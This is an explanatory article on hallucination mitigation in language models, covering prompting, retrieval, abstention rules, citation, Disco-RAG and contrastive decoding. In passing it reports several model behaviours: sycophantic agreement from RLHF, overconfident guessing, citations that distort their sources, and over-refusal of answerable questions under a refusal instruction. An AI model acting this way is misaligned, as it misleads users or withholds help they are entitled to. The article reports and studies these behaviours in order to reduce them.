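# Guiding language models towards factual output: one intervention or several across prompting, decoding, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

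## What is grounded output, and at which stages can a model be guided towards it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and it is used in chatbots, writing assistants and many search tools. Its best-known defect is hallucination, which means presenting as fact statements that are false or that its source documents do not support. Developers can make hallucinations rarer in several ways. They can place instructions or source passages in the prompt, change the rule that picks each word, train the model further on good answers, or score its answers and reinforce those that score well. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of many separate studies of such methods, Alansari and Luqman (2025) conclude that no single approach removes the problem and that combinations are more promising. Testing whether a particular combination works better than its best single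 method requires running the methods separately and together on the same questions.

### How a model writes

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens: whole words, parts of words or single letters. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, sets out the steps that follow. The model looks up a list of numbers, an embedding, for each token and sends the embeddings through a stack of layers, where each token's numbers take up information from its neighbours. Out of the network comes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

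P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Take the unfinished sentence "The author of *Pride and Prejudice* is", and suppose for simplicity that only "Jane", "Charles" and "Emily" can follow, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them about 67%, 24% and 9%. Choosing among them is the job of decoding. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest token every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so it would write "Charles" about once in four attempts, and the next step would then start from "Charles" and very probably continue with "Dickens". Each chosen token joins the text and the computation runs again, which gives a whole answer the probability

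P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

No term in that product measures whether the text is true. The model produces a true sentence only when its weights and the prompt make the sentence's tokens likely and the decoding rule selects them.

### What each stage can change

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers inside the network) until it assigns high probability to the text of a very large corpus. The model gains most of its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall without looking anything up, at this stage, along with many of its errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that errors follow even if every training text is true, provided the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match real frequencies. Unlike spelling,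 arbitrary facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern that a network can learn. A newly pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear very often, and models rarely get them wrong.

The later training stages are meant to correct this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on a smaller set of example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and shifts probability towards the better one; direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All three change the model's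 weights, so their effects, including unwanted ones, persist in every later conversation. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* identifies a systematic tendency to agree with the user as one side effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" can also teach the model to guess.

Prompting changes the model's input but not its weights. A developer can add instructions, worked examples, a plan, or documents that a search system has found (retrieval). The effect lasts as long as the added text is in the prompt. Decoding changes only how the system chooses each token from the model's probabilities, with the same weights and input.

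| Stage | What the developer supplies | What changes | How far the change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large text corpus | Weights | Every later answer |
| SFT | Example answers | Weights | Every later answer |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers, one marked better | Weights | Every later answer |
| RL | A scoring rule for the model's own answers | Weights | Every later answer |
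| Prompting | Instructions, examples or documents | Input | The current conversation |
| Decoding | A rule for choosing tokens | Choice of token | The current answer |

*A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models* (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, 2024) classifies the methods differently, placing new decoding strategies and fine-tuning under "model development" and retrieval under "prompt engineering". Sorting methods by what they change is more useful for studying combinations, because it shows where two methods interact. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 45% and the correct answer, "Jane", 40%. A decoding rule that favours "Jane" would correct the answer, and so would fine-tuning that raises "Jane" to 70%. Using both would correct the same error, so the two gains do not add. Other pairs could work better together than separately. For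 example, teaching a model to rely on passages in its prompt helps little when there are none, but considerably more when retrieval supplies them.

### Grounded and factual

In the university lecture *Grounding*, Datta, Mitchell and Taly (2023) define a response as grounded in a body of documents if and only if a reader can attribute every claim in it to one of those documents. A single claim y passes their test against a set of evidence A if a human reader would affirm "According to A, y". A factual claim is true of the world, whether or not any document supports it.

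Output can be grounded without being true, or true without being grounded. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of hallucinations in summaries, gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. A summary that repeats this is grounded but false, while one that says "water is odorless" is true but counts as a hallucination under the benchmark's definition. A true statement can also be ungrounded without contradicting its source. In Alansari and Luqman's example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be accurate, but the reference text does not contain it.

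So an intervention can make a model's output more grounded but less factual, or the reverse. Retrieval ties the output to the retrieved documents, which makes it more factual only to the extent that the documents are right. Training that strengthens recall of true facts may lead a model to correct errors in a passage it should only have summarized. Someone asking a general question wants a true answer, but a hospital that wants summaries of patient records would probably choose grounding, because a silent correction hides the error in the record.

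Researchers define "factuality" differently, which affects how to read their results. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and notes that "factuality" means agreement with world knowledge for some researchers and agreement with the source for others. The distinction mattered early in work on summarization. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) observes that most systems are trained to maximize the likelihood of a reference summary, word by word, and that a text can score well on this measure while contradicting its input. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) sorts the names and other entities in a summary into those a reader can infer from the source, those absent from it but true, and those absent and false. Deleting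 the entities that are true but absent from the source makes a summary more grounded without making it more accurate.

The meanings of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination also vary between papers. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source does not support. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for contradictions of the prompt, such as a wrong count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and "extrinsic" for contradictions of the training data or external reality. The 1797 remark, if true, is a hallucination only under Alansari and Luqman's definitions.

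### Counting right answers, wrong answers and silence

For short questions with one right answer, a grader sorts responses into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a), where the model declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions without search or other tools, define:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

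Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The abstention rate is *a* divided by the same total. The hallucination rate here is unusual in leaving correct answers out of the denominator. It is the share of cases without a correct answer in which the model gave a wrong one. Other authors use the same name for wrong answers divided by all questions. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instead counts a correct abstention as accurate and defines hallucination as answering when the model should have abstained. Its stress test consists of 100 questions with no evidence attached. Abstaining is always the right response to these, so even a true answer from memory counts as a hallucination.

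A long answer has to be graded in smaller units, so an evaluator splits it into claims, checks each against the sources, and reports the share that the sources support. In an example from Datta and colleagues, a response makes two claims about a Tesla Model X: that it has falcon-wing doors, which the documents confirm, and that it was the best-selling car of 2022, which they do not. The share of supported claims is 50%. In an automatic version, a model trained to recognize entailment gives sentence i a support score sᵢⱼ against passage j. The sentence's overall score is 1 − Πⱼ(1 − sᵢⱼ), so a sentence that scores 0.6 against one passage and 0.5 against another gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The response's score is the average over its sentences. The method has known weaknesses. A sentence like "Sure! I can help you with that" has no supporting source, though it doesn't need one, and a sentence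 that joins claims from two documents can be scored as unsupported by either document alone. When a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) does the checking, the absolute score also depends on which judge is used.

All of these measures depend on when a model abstains as well as on its knowledge. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right and four wrong. The table shows this model under different patterns of abstention, with its knowledge unchanged.

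| Habit | Right / wrong / abstained | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a) | Wrong, of answers given | Net index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 6 / 4 / 0 | 60% | 40% | 100% | 40% | +20 |
| Skips five at random | 3 / 2 / 5 | 30% | 20% | 29% | 40% | +10 |
| Skips the four it is least sure of | 5 / 1 / 4 | 50% | 10% | 20% | 17% | +40 |
| Skips everything | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0 |

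Skipping questions by coin toss lowers the hallucination rate from 100% to 29%, but it does not make the answers the model gives any more reliable. Counting only those answers in the fifth column of figures, 40% are wrong both before and after. Abstaining on the doubtful questions is a real improvement, although it still loses a correct answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, the company's set of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. The newer model made about a third as many errors while getting slightly fewer questions right, but the two models may differ in much besides caution. Kalai and colleagues held the model fixed. They had it answer each SimpleQA question twice, asked the same model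 whether the two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with an abstention if they did not. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while correct minus wrong answers rose from 43 to 52 points. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and abstentions rose from 1% to 30%. The added abstentions replaced 19 points of wrong answers and 10 points of correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

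The net index subtracts one point for each error. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always declined to answer would have ranked fourth. Models have improved a great deal since. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means that 12% of its responses are wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of non-correct responses that are wrong, is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate at 8%, presumably because it declines a great many questions. A hallucination rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the accuracy and abstention rates.

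### Judging a pair of interventions

Call the score with neither intervention s₀, the scores with one alone s_A and s_B, and the score with both s_AB, all on a measure where higher is better. Someone deciding whether to use the pair cares first about the gain over the best part:

Gain over best part = s_AB − max(s_A, s_B)

If it is positive, the two interventions compound; if it is negative, they interfere, and the better one does more good without its partner. The interaction answers a different question, whether the two separate gains add up:

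Interaction = s_AB − s_A − s_B + s₀

If the gains from A and B simply add, the predicted score with both is s₀ + (s_A − s₀) + (s_B − s₀). The interaction is the actual score, s_AB, minus that prediction. It equals (s_AB − s_A) − (s_B − s₀), or B's gain on top of A minus B's gain alone.

Take an invented case with scores of 60, 70, 68 and 74. Intervention A adds 10 points by itself and B adds 8, so addition predicts 78. The pair reaches 74. That is 4 points above the better part, and the interaction is 74 − 70 − 68 + 60 = −4. The pair is worth having and yet delivers less than its parts seemed to promise, since B's 8 points shrink to 4 once A is in place. The first three scores leave the fourth wide open:

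| s_AB, given 60, 70 and 68 | Gain over best part | Interaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +10 | +2 | Compounds, with more than the sum of the gains |
| 78 | +8 | 0 | Compounds, exactly additive |
| 74 | +4 | −4 | Compounds, with less than the sum |
| 70 | 0 | −8 | B adds nothing to A |
| 66 | −4 | −12 | Interferes |

Published comparisons often lack one of the four conditions. In this example, a paper that reports only s₀ and s_AB would show a rise of 14 points, most of which A could have produced alone. A paper that also reports s_A shows that B adds 4 points on top of A, but B alone might have scored 75, in which case adding A to it lowered the score. Without s₀, one can still calculate the gain over the better single intervention, but not the interaction. Taking s_A from one study and s_B from another rarely helps, because the baselines, question sets and judges differ.

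Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, show that the sum of techniques' separate gains can be a poor predictor of their combined gain. They varied the parts of systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. Adding the three largest separate gains in retrieval quality (how well the system ranks relevant documents) predicted a 47% improvement over the baseline, but the system that contained all three techniques improved by 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72% of the predicted gain, with a median of 41%. They suggest that one cause is overlap, where one technique already does some of the filtering that another would do. For the share of claims that the retrieved text supports, the separate gains predicted 28% and the best full system reached 32%.

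Neither comparison is a clean four-condition test. The combined retrieval system also differed from the baseline in other components, and the 32% comes from the best of many systems, a selection that makes the result look better than it is. A more controlled part of the study crossed five ways of rewriting the query with four ways of checking the evidence or the answer. Half of the 20 combinations differed by at least two points from the sum of the separate effects, some above it and some below. With the same draft-and-verify method, splitting the question into sub-questions scored 4.7 points above the additive prediction, while broadening the query scored 4.1 below it. Since these two methods are similar and apply at the same stage, general principles are unlikely to predict such interactions.

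Testing every combination of k interventions takes 2ᵏ conditions, so two interventions need four and five need 32. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model, using a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 combinations, each run from two random starting points. It measured prediction error in pretraining, which is not direct evidence about factuality, but the same logic applies. One change, an extra gate in the network, lowered the error by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline. Averaged over the tested combinations, it raised the error by 0.0018, which is within the margin of noise. A paper that tested only the gate would have reported an improvement. Running half the combinations does make some effects inseparable, because the measured interaction between two changes also includes the interaction among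 the other three.

An interaction estimate is noisier than a single score. At 70% accuracy on 400 questions, a single score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the four scores vary independently, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, about 4.6 points, so the −4 in the invented case could easily be due to chance. With the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the interaction's standard error would be about 1.4 points. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the error too, because a hard question then tends to lower all four scores together.

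A ceiling on scores can produce a negative interaction between two interventions even if neither interferes with the other. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark has faults such as ambiguous questions, so even a perfect model would score only about 97%. If a model starts at 85% and two interventions separately raise it to 93% and 92%, adding their gains predicts 100%. With a ceiling of 97%, the interaction is at best −3 points, however well the methods work together. The same problem arose in research on the attentional blink, the tendency to miss a second target that appears shortly after a first. Experiments disagreed on whether a harder first target makes the blink worse. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* found that in every experiment with such an interaction, the accuracy curves for easier and harder first targets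 converged near the 100% limit, while in the others they ran roughly parallel.

Gains can also shrink well below the ceiling, because fewer errors are left to remove. In the invented case, A cuts the errors from 40 to 30, a quarter of them, and B cuts them from 40 to 32, a fifth. If each removed the same fraction whether or not the other was present, 40 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 24 errors would remain and the pair would score 76. Two unrelated methods would therefore produce half of the interaction of −4, and only the other 2 points suggest that A and B partly duplicate each other. Harder questions leave more errors to remove, which is one reason to drop saturated ones, as Artificial Analysis did in its latest version. A ceiling cannot make a pair score lower than the better of its two methods, so a score of 66 in the invented case would need another explanation, such as chance or one method undoing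 the other's gains.

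## What can the prompt achieve on its own?

Text added to a prompt can supply facts the model never learned, or make it more likely to use facts it has already learned. If a fact is in neither the weights nor the supplied sources, the model can only produce it by a lucky guess, however the prompt is worded. The model may also not follow the supplied sources, because they only shift the probabilities of the next tokens.

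A question from Liu's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Discourse-Grounded Text Generation*, illustrates what each kind of prompt can do: "Does vitamin D supplementation reduce flu risk in adults?" Without sources, a model answers from parametric knowledge, which may come as much from vitamin advertising as from clinical trials.

### Retrieval

Before any question arrives, a retrieval system cuts its documents into passages (256 tokens each in Liu's experiments) and indexes them. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, describe two ways of matching passages to a question. Keyword methods such as BM25 add up a score for every word t that the question x and the passage d share:

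Score(x, d) = Σₜ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k + 1) / [f(t, d) + k × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, IDF(t) gives rare words more weight, |d| / avgdl is the passage's length relative to the average, and k and b are constants. With k = 1.5 and a passage of average length, a word contributes 1 × IDF if it occurs once, 1.43 × IDF if it occurs twice and 2.17 × IDF if it occurs ten times, so each repetition adds less. A passage that mentions only "influenza" scores zero for the word "flu". Embedding methods can find it, because a neural network turns the question and each passage into vectors, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The score is the dot product of the two vectors.

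Sunil and colleagues formally define the answer's probability as an average over the retrieved documents, P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) × P(d | x). In their pipeline, however, the system puts the best-scoring passages and the question into one prompt, and the model has to reconcile them. Liu's vitamin D example shows how this can fail. One passage reports a 12% lower incidence in winter among deficient adults, and another finds no significant overall effect across 15 randomized trials. An ordinary retrieval system answers that vitamin D helps reduce flu risk, which leaves out the condition even though the passages contained the necessary evidence. In one of Liu's case studies, the system contradicted a retrieved passage outright, answering that the 2006 World Cup final was in Munich when the passage placed it in Berlin.

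### Instructions to abstain

A developer can also tell the model when to decline to answer. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds L / (1 + L). For a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

Kalai and colleagues added such scoring rules to SimpleQA questions and tested them with and without the consistency check described earlier, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Their figures cover each method alone, both together, and neither. The scores below are right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, with the threshold at 50%.

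| Model | Neither | Stated rule | Consistency check | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 | +3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 | +2 | −11 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 | +4 | −15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 | +3 | −4 |

Combining the two interventions works slightly better than using either alone in all four models. In three of them, the combined gain is well below the sum of the separate gains, presumably because both interventions remove many of the same doubtful answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero with the stated rule but without the check, so always abstaining would have done better.

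Instructions can nevertheless greatly change how often a model abstains. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of SimpleQA questions by default and on 1.5% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. Right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave by default, which suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

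Mohamadi, Wang and Li (*Honesty over Accuracy*, 2025) found almost no response to such instructions. They told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer on school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right nine times in ten loses 9.1 points per question on average, whereas it would lose nothing by abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. Kalai and colleagues' results show that this conclusion is too general. The tasks probably explain part of the difference, because a model either recalls an obscure fact or doesn't, but it can always work its way to some answer on a mathematics problem. The studies also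 used different models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the earlier one and Gemini 3 Pro in the later one.

A negative result may also be due to the prompt's wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the researchers told models to abstain below a stated level of confidence. The instruction they had written for GPT-4o barely affected Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on under 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%, as it should.

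Telling a model to refuse when it can't answer can make it abstain more often without making it better at judging when to abstain. *Dr. No* (2026) tested an explicit refusal instruction on models that answer questions about images. The models got much better at declining unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones collapsed.

### Instructions to cite

A prompt can instruct the model to cite a source for each claim, so that a reader can check that the 12% figure comes from the first passage and applies only to deficient adults. But the citation is also generated text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attaches a citation, by replacing parts of the network's internal activity and observing how the output changed. This depended heavily on shallow cues such as matching mentions of the same entity. A model that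 works this way could easily cite a passage about vitamin D and flu for a claim that the passage contradicts.

Larger systems cite unreliably as well. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citing sentences with the pages they cited. According to a judge model, 30.6% of the citations distorted their source. GPT-5 chose unsuitable pages only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of cases. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable pages more often (30.1%) but misrepresented its sources less often (12.3%).

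The prompt in that study gave no instruction about citing, so the figures describe default behaviour. An explicit instruction might improve citation quality, but the gain may be limited because differences between providers explain 88–96% of the variation. Seo and colleagues attribute these differences largely to the search systems, and a prompt has little influence over which pages a search engine returns.

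### Reasoning, follow-up questions and plans

Other prompts have the model write something before its final answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, it writes out its reasoning, and the answer then depends partly on that text. A model that has written "the 12% figure covers only deficient adults" is less likely to conclude that vitamin D protects adults in general. But Mohamadi and colleagues note that reasoning models often give a definite answer even when their reasoning expresses uncertainty.

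Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced chain-of-verification in 2023. The model first drafts an answer, such as "Vitamin D helps reduce flu risk". It then writes questions to test the draft, such as "Which adults had fewer infections?" and "What did the 15 trials find overall?" In stricter versions of the method, it answers these questions in fresh prompts that leave out the draft, because the model is more likely to repeat a mistake that is already in its prompt. Finally, it compares the answers with the draft and rewrites the draft.

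This procedure can recover the missing condition if the follow-up prompts contain the two passages. Otherwise, the check relies on the same memory that produced the error. Access to outside information doesn't guarantee a good check either. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models to judge 100 bibliographic entries, half of them invalid, with web search and step-by-step reasoning enabled. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56%, but it flagged 44 of the 50 valid entries as well as all 50 invalid ones.

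A written plan sets out what the answer should contain, and in what order, before the model writes it. Such plans seem to help only a little by themselves. Liu had Llama-3.3-70B write a free-form plan from the retrieved passages on Loong, a benchmark of questions about long collections of documents. The model's score, assigned by a judge model, rose from 49.33 to 50.64 out of 100. It reached 51.38 when the model planned before retrieving.

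### Disco-RAG: a plan built on the structure of the evidence

Liu's own method, Disco-RAG, works out how the pieces of evidence relate before the model plans anything. It draws on rhetorical structure theory, a framework from linguistics that divides a text into clause-like units and labels the relations between them. Usually one unit, the nucleus, carries the main point and another, the satellite, supplements it. The same model can carry out every step, and its weights stay fixed:

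1. The model splits each passage into units and arranges them in a tree. In the first vitamin D passage, the tree can tie the 12% reduction to its condition, that the adults were deficient.
2. The model reads all the passages together and labels the relation from each passage to each other one, such as support, contrast or elaboration, or marks the pair as unrelated. Ten passages give 90 ordered pairs.
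3. From the question, the passages, the trees and this graph of relations, the model writes a plan. For vitamin D the plan runs from background through the claim and the qualified evidence to a conclusion.
4. The model answers with all of this material in its prompt: not broadly effective overall, with a possible benefit for deficient adults.

Liu compared the method with ordinary retrieval, and with giving the model the full input, on three benchmarks. ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need long answers. In SciNews, the model summarizes scientific articles for general readers. SummaC, the measure for SciNews in the table, estimates how well the article supports the summary. All these results use Llama-3.3-70B.

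| Benchmark and measure | Full input | Ordinary retrieval | Disco-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loong, 10,000–50,000 tokens, judge's score | 59.54 | 62.78 | 71.00 |
| Loong, 200,000–250,000 tokens, judge's score | 32.21 | 35.61 | 54.62 |
| ASQA, exact match | 22.7 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| SciNews, SummaC | 54.73 | 60.39 | 69.48 |

Across all four of Loong's length ranges, the judge's score rose from 49.33 to 62.07. Exact matches with the reference answer rose less, from 17% to 24%. Three human raters also scored summaries of 15 SciNews articles for faithfulness on a three-point scale, giving ordinary retrieval 1.67, Disco-RAG 2.53 and human-written summaries 2.88. These gains are large for a method that needs no training. With Disco-RAG, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.94 on Loong, beating the 70-billion-parameter model with ordinary retrieval.

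To find out which components matter, Liu removed each one in turn and, in a separate test, altered a random portion of each. The intact system scored 62.07 on Loong, which is the baseline for the scores below.

| Component | Removed | Partly deleted | Partly shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees within passages | 56.22 | 56.77 | 55.15 (nucleus and satellite roles), 55.48 (relation labels) |
| Graph between passages | 57.10 | 57.60 | 55.82 (directions), 55.50 (relation labels) |
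| Plan | 59.75 | 58.14 | 57.50 (order of steps) |

The trees and the graph contribute most. Shuffling a component always gave a lower score than removing it, by 0.7 to 2.3 points, so misleading structure seems to be worse than none. Liu ran each setting only once, so the smaller gaps could be chance. Liu also points out that every corrupted version still beat ordinary retrieval, but the other two components were intact each time, which weakens this evidence. Corruption is a practical concern because the model's own analysis is imperfect. Human annotators who checked 30 examples judged 72% of the trees, 80% of the graphs and 93% of the plans acceptable.

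The gain probably does not come simply from an extra pass over the passages. When the model only linked passages with words such as "however" and "because", it scored 50.41, about one point above ordinary retrieval. Disco-RAG is not especially resistant to bad retrieval. As Liu replaced more of the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, Disco-RAG's score fell by 5.9 points, compared with 4.1 for ordinary retrieval, although it kept most of its lead.

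The ablation also gives a rough idea of whether the components' gains add up. Removing the trees, the graph and the plan one at a time lowers the score by 5.85, 4.97 and 2.32 points. These losses sum to 13.14, close to the total gain of 12.74, which is consistent with additive contributions. But Liu did not test the trees or the graph alone, so positive and negative interactions could be cancelling out. A free-form plan adds 1.31 points to ordinary retrieval, and the discourse-based plan adds 2.32 on top of the trees and graph, which would make the plan's interaction with them +1.01. However, the two plans differ in kind, which may account for some of that difference.

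### How stable are the answers?

Most of these scores come from a single version of each prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) varied the prompt and looked at individual answers as well as overall accuracy. They found that different versions of a prompt can get similar accuracy while producing different answers to the same questions, an effect they call prompt multiplicity.

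Their main measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt lead to different answers. It tends to rise with the number of versions, because a single deviating version is enough. A second measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two randomly chosen versions agree on a given question. If four of five versions lead to the same answer, six of the ten possible pairs agree, so self-consistency is 0.6. Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-sensitive when its self-consistency is below 0.8.

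Researchers shuffled the order of the options in Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Average accuracy was 34.8% for Llama2-13B-Chat and 34.6% for Llama3-8B-Instruct, with a standard deviation across orders of no more than about half a point for either model. Yet Llama2 changed its answer on 61% of the questions and Llama3 on 31%. This share, called ambiguity, ranged from 31% to 61% across the largest model from each of six families. On TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions, it was only 17% to 23%, and most of the errors were stable across prompts. Most of the prompt changes were to order, and only some benchmarks included paraphrases. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well give more consistent answers.

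The distinction matters for self-checking. One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama3-8B chose different drugs when the order of the options changed, a warning sign that repeating the question would reveal. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, so asking it again would only have made the answer look more reliable. Ganesh and colleagues found the same pattern in four automatic methods of detecting hallucinations. On TruthfulQA, the average scores from all four methods differed significantly between stable and unstable answers, but none differed significantly between right and wrong ones.

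Retrieval should help with stable errors, since it brings in information from outside the model. Ganesh and colleagues tested it with paraphrased questions on two benchmarks built from Wikipedia. With retrieval, many more answers became consistently right. Among the remaining errors, more moved from stable to unstable than the other way, because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. Their system used BM25, which depends on exact words, so someone who asks about "influenza" instead of "flu" may get different passages and therefore a different answer. Embedding-based retrieval would probably vary less. The added instability may be useful, since a consistency check can catch an error that changes with the wording but not one that the model repeats every time.

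## What can be gained while the words are being chosen?

A model can have the right passage in its prompt and still contradict it, as Liu's system did when it placed the 2006 World Cup final in Munich. The passage presumably made "Berlin" more likely, but not enough for the model to choose it. Decoding methods try to correct such errors by changing how each word is chosen, though they can't supply a fact that is in neither the weights nor the prompt.

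Many of these methods compute the next token's logits twice, once normally and once in a deliberately worse way, and then exaggerate the difference. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, give the general formula for this contrastive decoding:

P(next token) = softmax(z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z⁺ is the normal set of logits, z⁻ is the worse set, and α is the strength of the contrast. In early versions, z⁻ came from a smaller model. Other decoding rules force the output to fit a grammar, such as JSON's, but a correctly formatted answer can still be false.

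### Contrasting predictions with and without the source

In context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), the worse set of logits comes from the same model without the document. Their example is a question about how many World Cups Argentina has won. Meta's LLaMA model answered "Two" even with a document in its prompt that listed wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. The method samples from

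softmax[(1 + α) × logits with the document − α × logits without it]

The table shows one choice with invented logits and α = 1, so each contrasted logit is twice the value in the first column minus the value in the second.

| Next token | Logit with document | Logit without | Ordinary probability | Contrasted logit | Contrasted probability | Same, implausible tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
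| Two | 2.0 | 3.0 | 57% | 1.0 | 8% | 17% |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.5 | 35% | 2.5 | 34% | 77% |
| One | 0 | 0 | 8% | 0 | 3% | 6% |
| Seven | −3.0 | −9.0 | 0.4% | 3.0 | 56% | 0% |

The document makes "Three" more likely and "Two" less likely, but "Two" is still ahead under ordinary decoding. The contrast puts "Three" ahead of "Two", but it also puts "Seven" first, because "Seven" is very unlikely with the document and far less likely without it. Many contrastive methods therefore add a plausibility constraint, which discards any token whose ordinary probability is less than a fraction β of the top token's. With β = 0.1, the cut-off here is 5.7%, so "Seven" is discarded and "Three" is chosen.

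Shi and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and on questions with a supporting document. They scored the summaries (XSum) with FactKB, an automatic estimate of factual consistency with the article. For the questions, Natural Questions (NQ) uses the original documents, while NQ-Swap uses documents in which a random name or other entity replaces the answer, and the model scores a point for giving the replacement.

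| Model | XSum, FactKB | NQ, exact match | NQ-Swap, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 38.2 → 45.6 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 14.7 → 29.0 |
| LLaMA-30B | 47.7 → 66.4 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 9.6 → 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5 11B (instruction-tuned) | 29.8 → 35.0 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 73.0 → 77.1 |

NQ-Swap measures grounding and penalizes factuality, since the answer it counts as correct is usually false. A system that used this method with an inaccurate document would repeat the document's errors more reliably.

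The gains are much smaller for FLAN-T5, the only model in the table trained to follow instructions. It got worse on NQ, possibly because its instruction training had included NQ. It gained little on XSum, even though it started with the lowest score of the three and so had room to improve.

### Contrasting layers of the network

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) takes the worse set of predictions from an earlier layer of the same network, so it needs neither a document nor a second model. A network normally computes its logits from the last layer. Applying the same final step to an earlier layer shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the paper's illustration, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. "Seattle", a plausible wrong answer, has a similar probability throughout the layers, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones.

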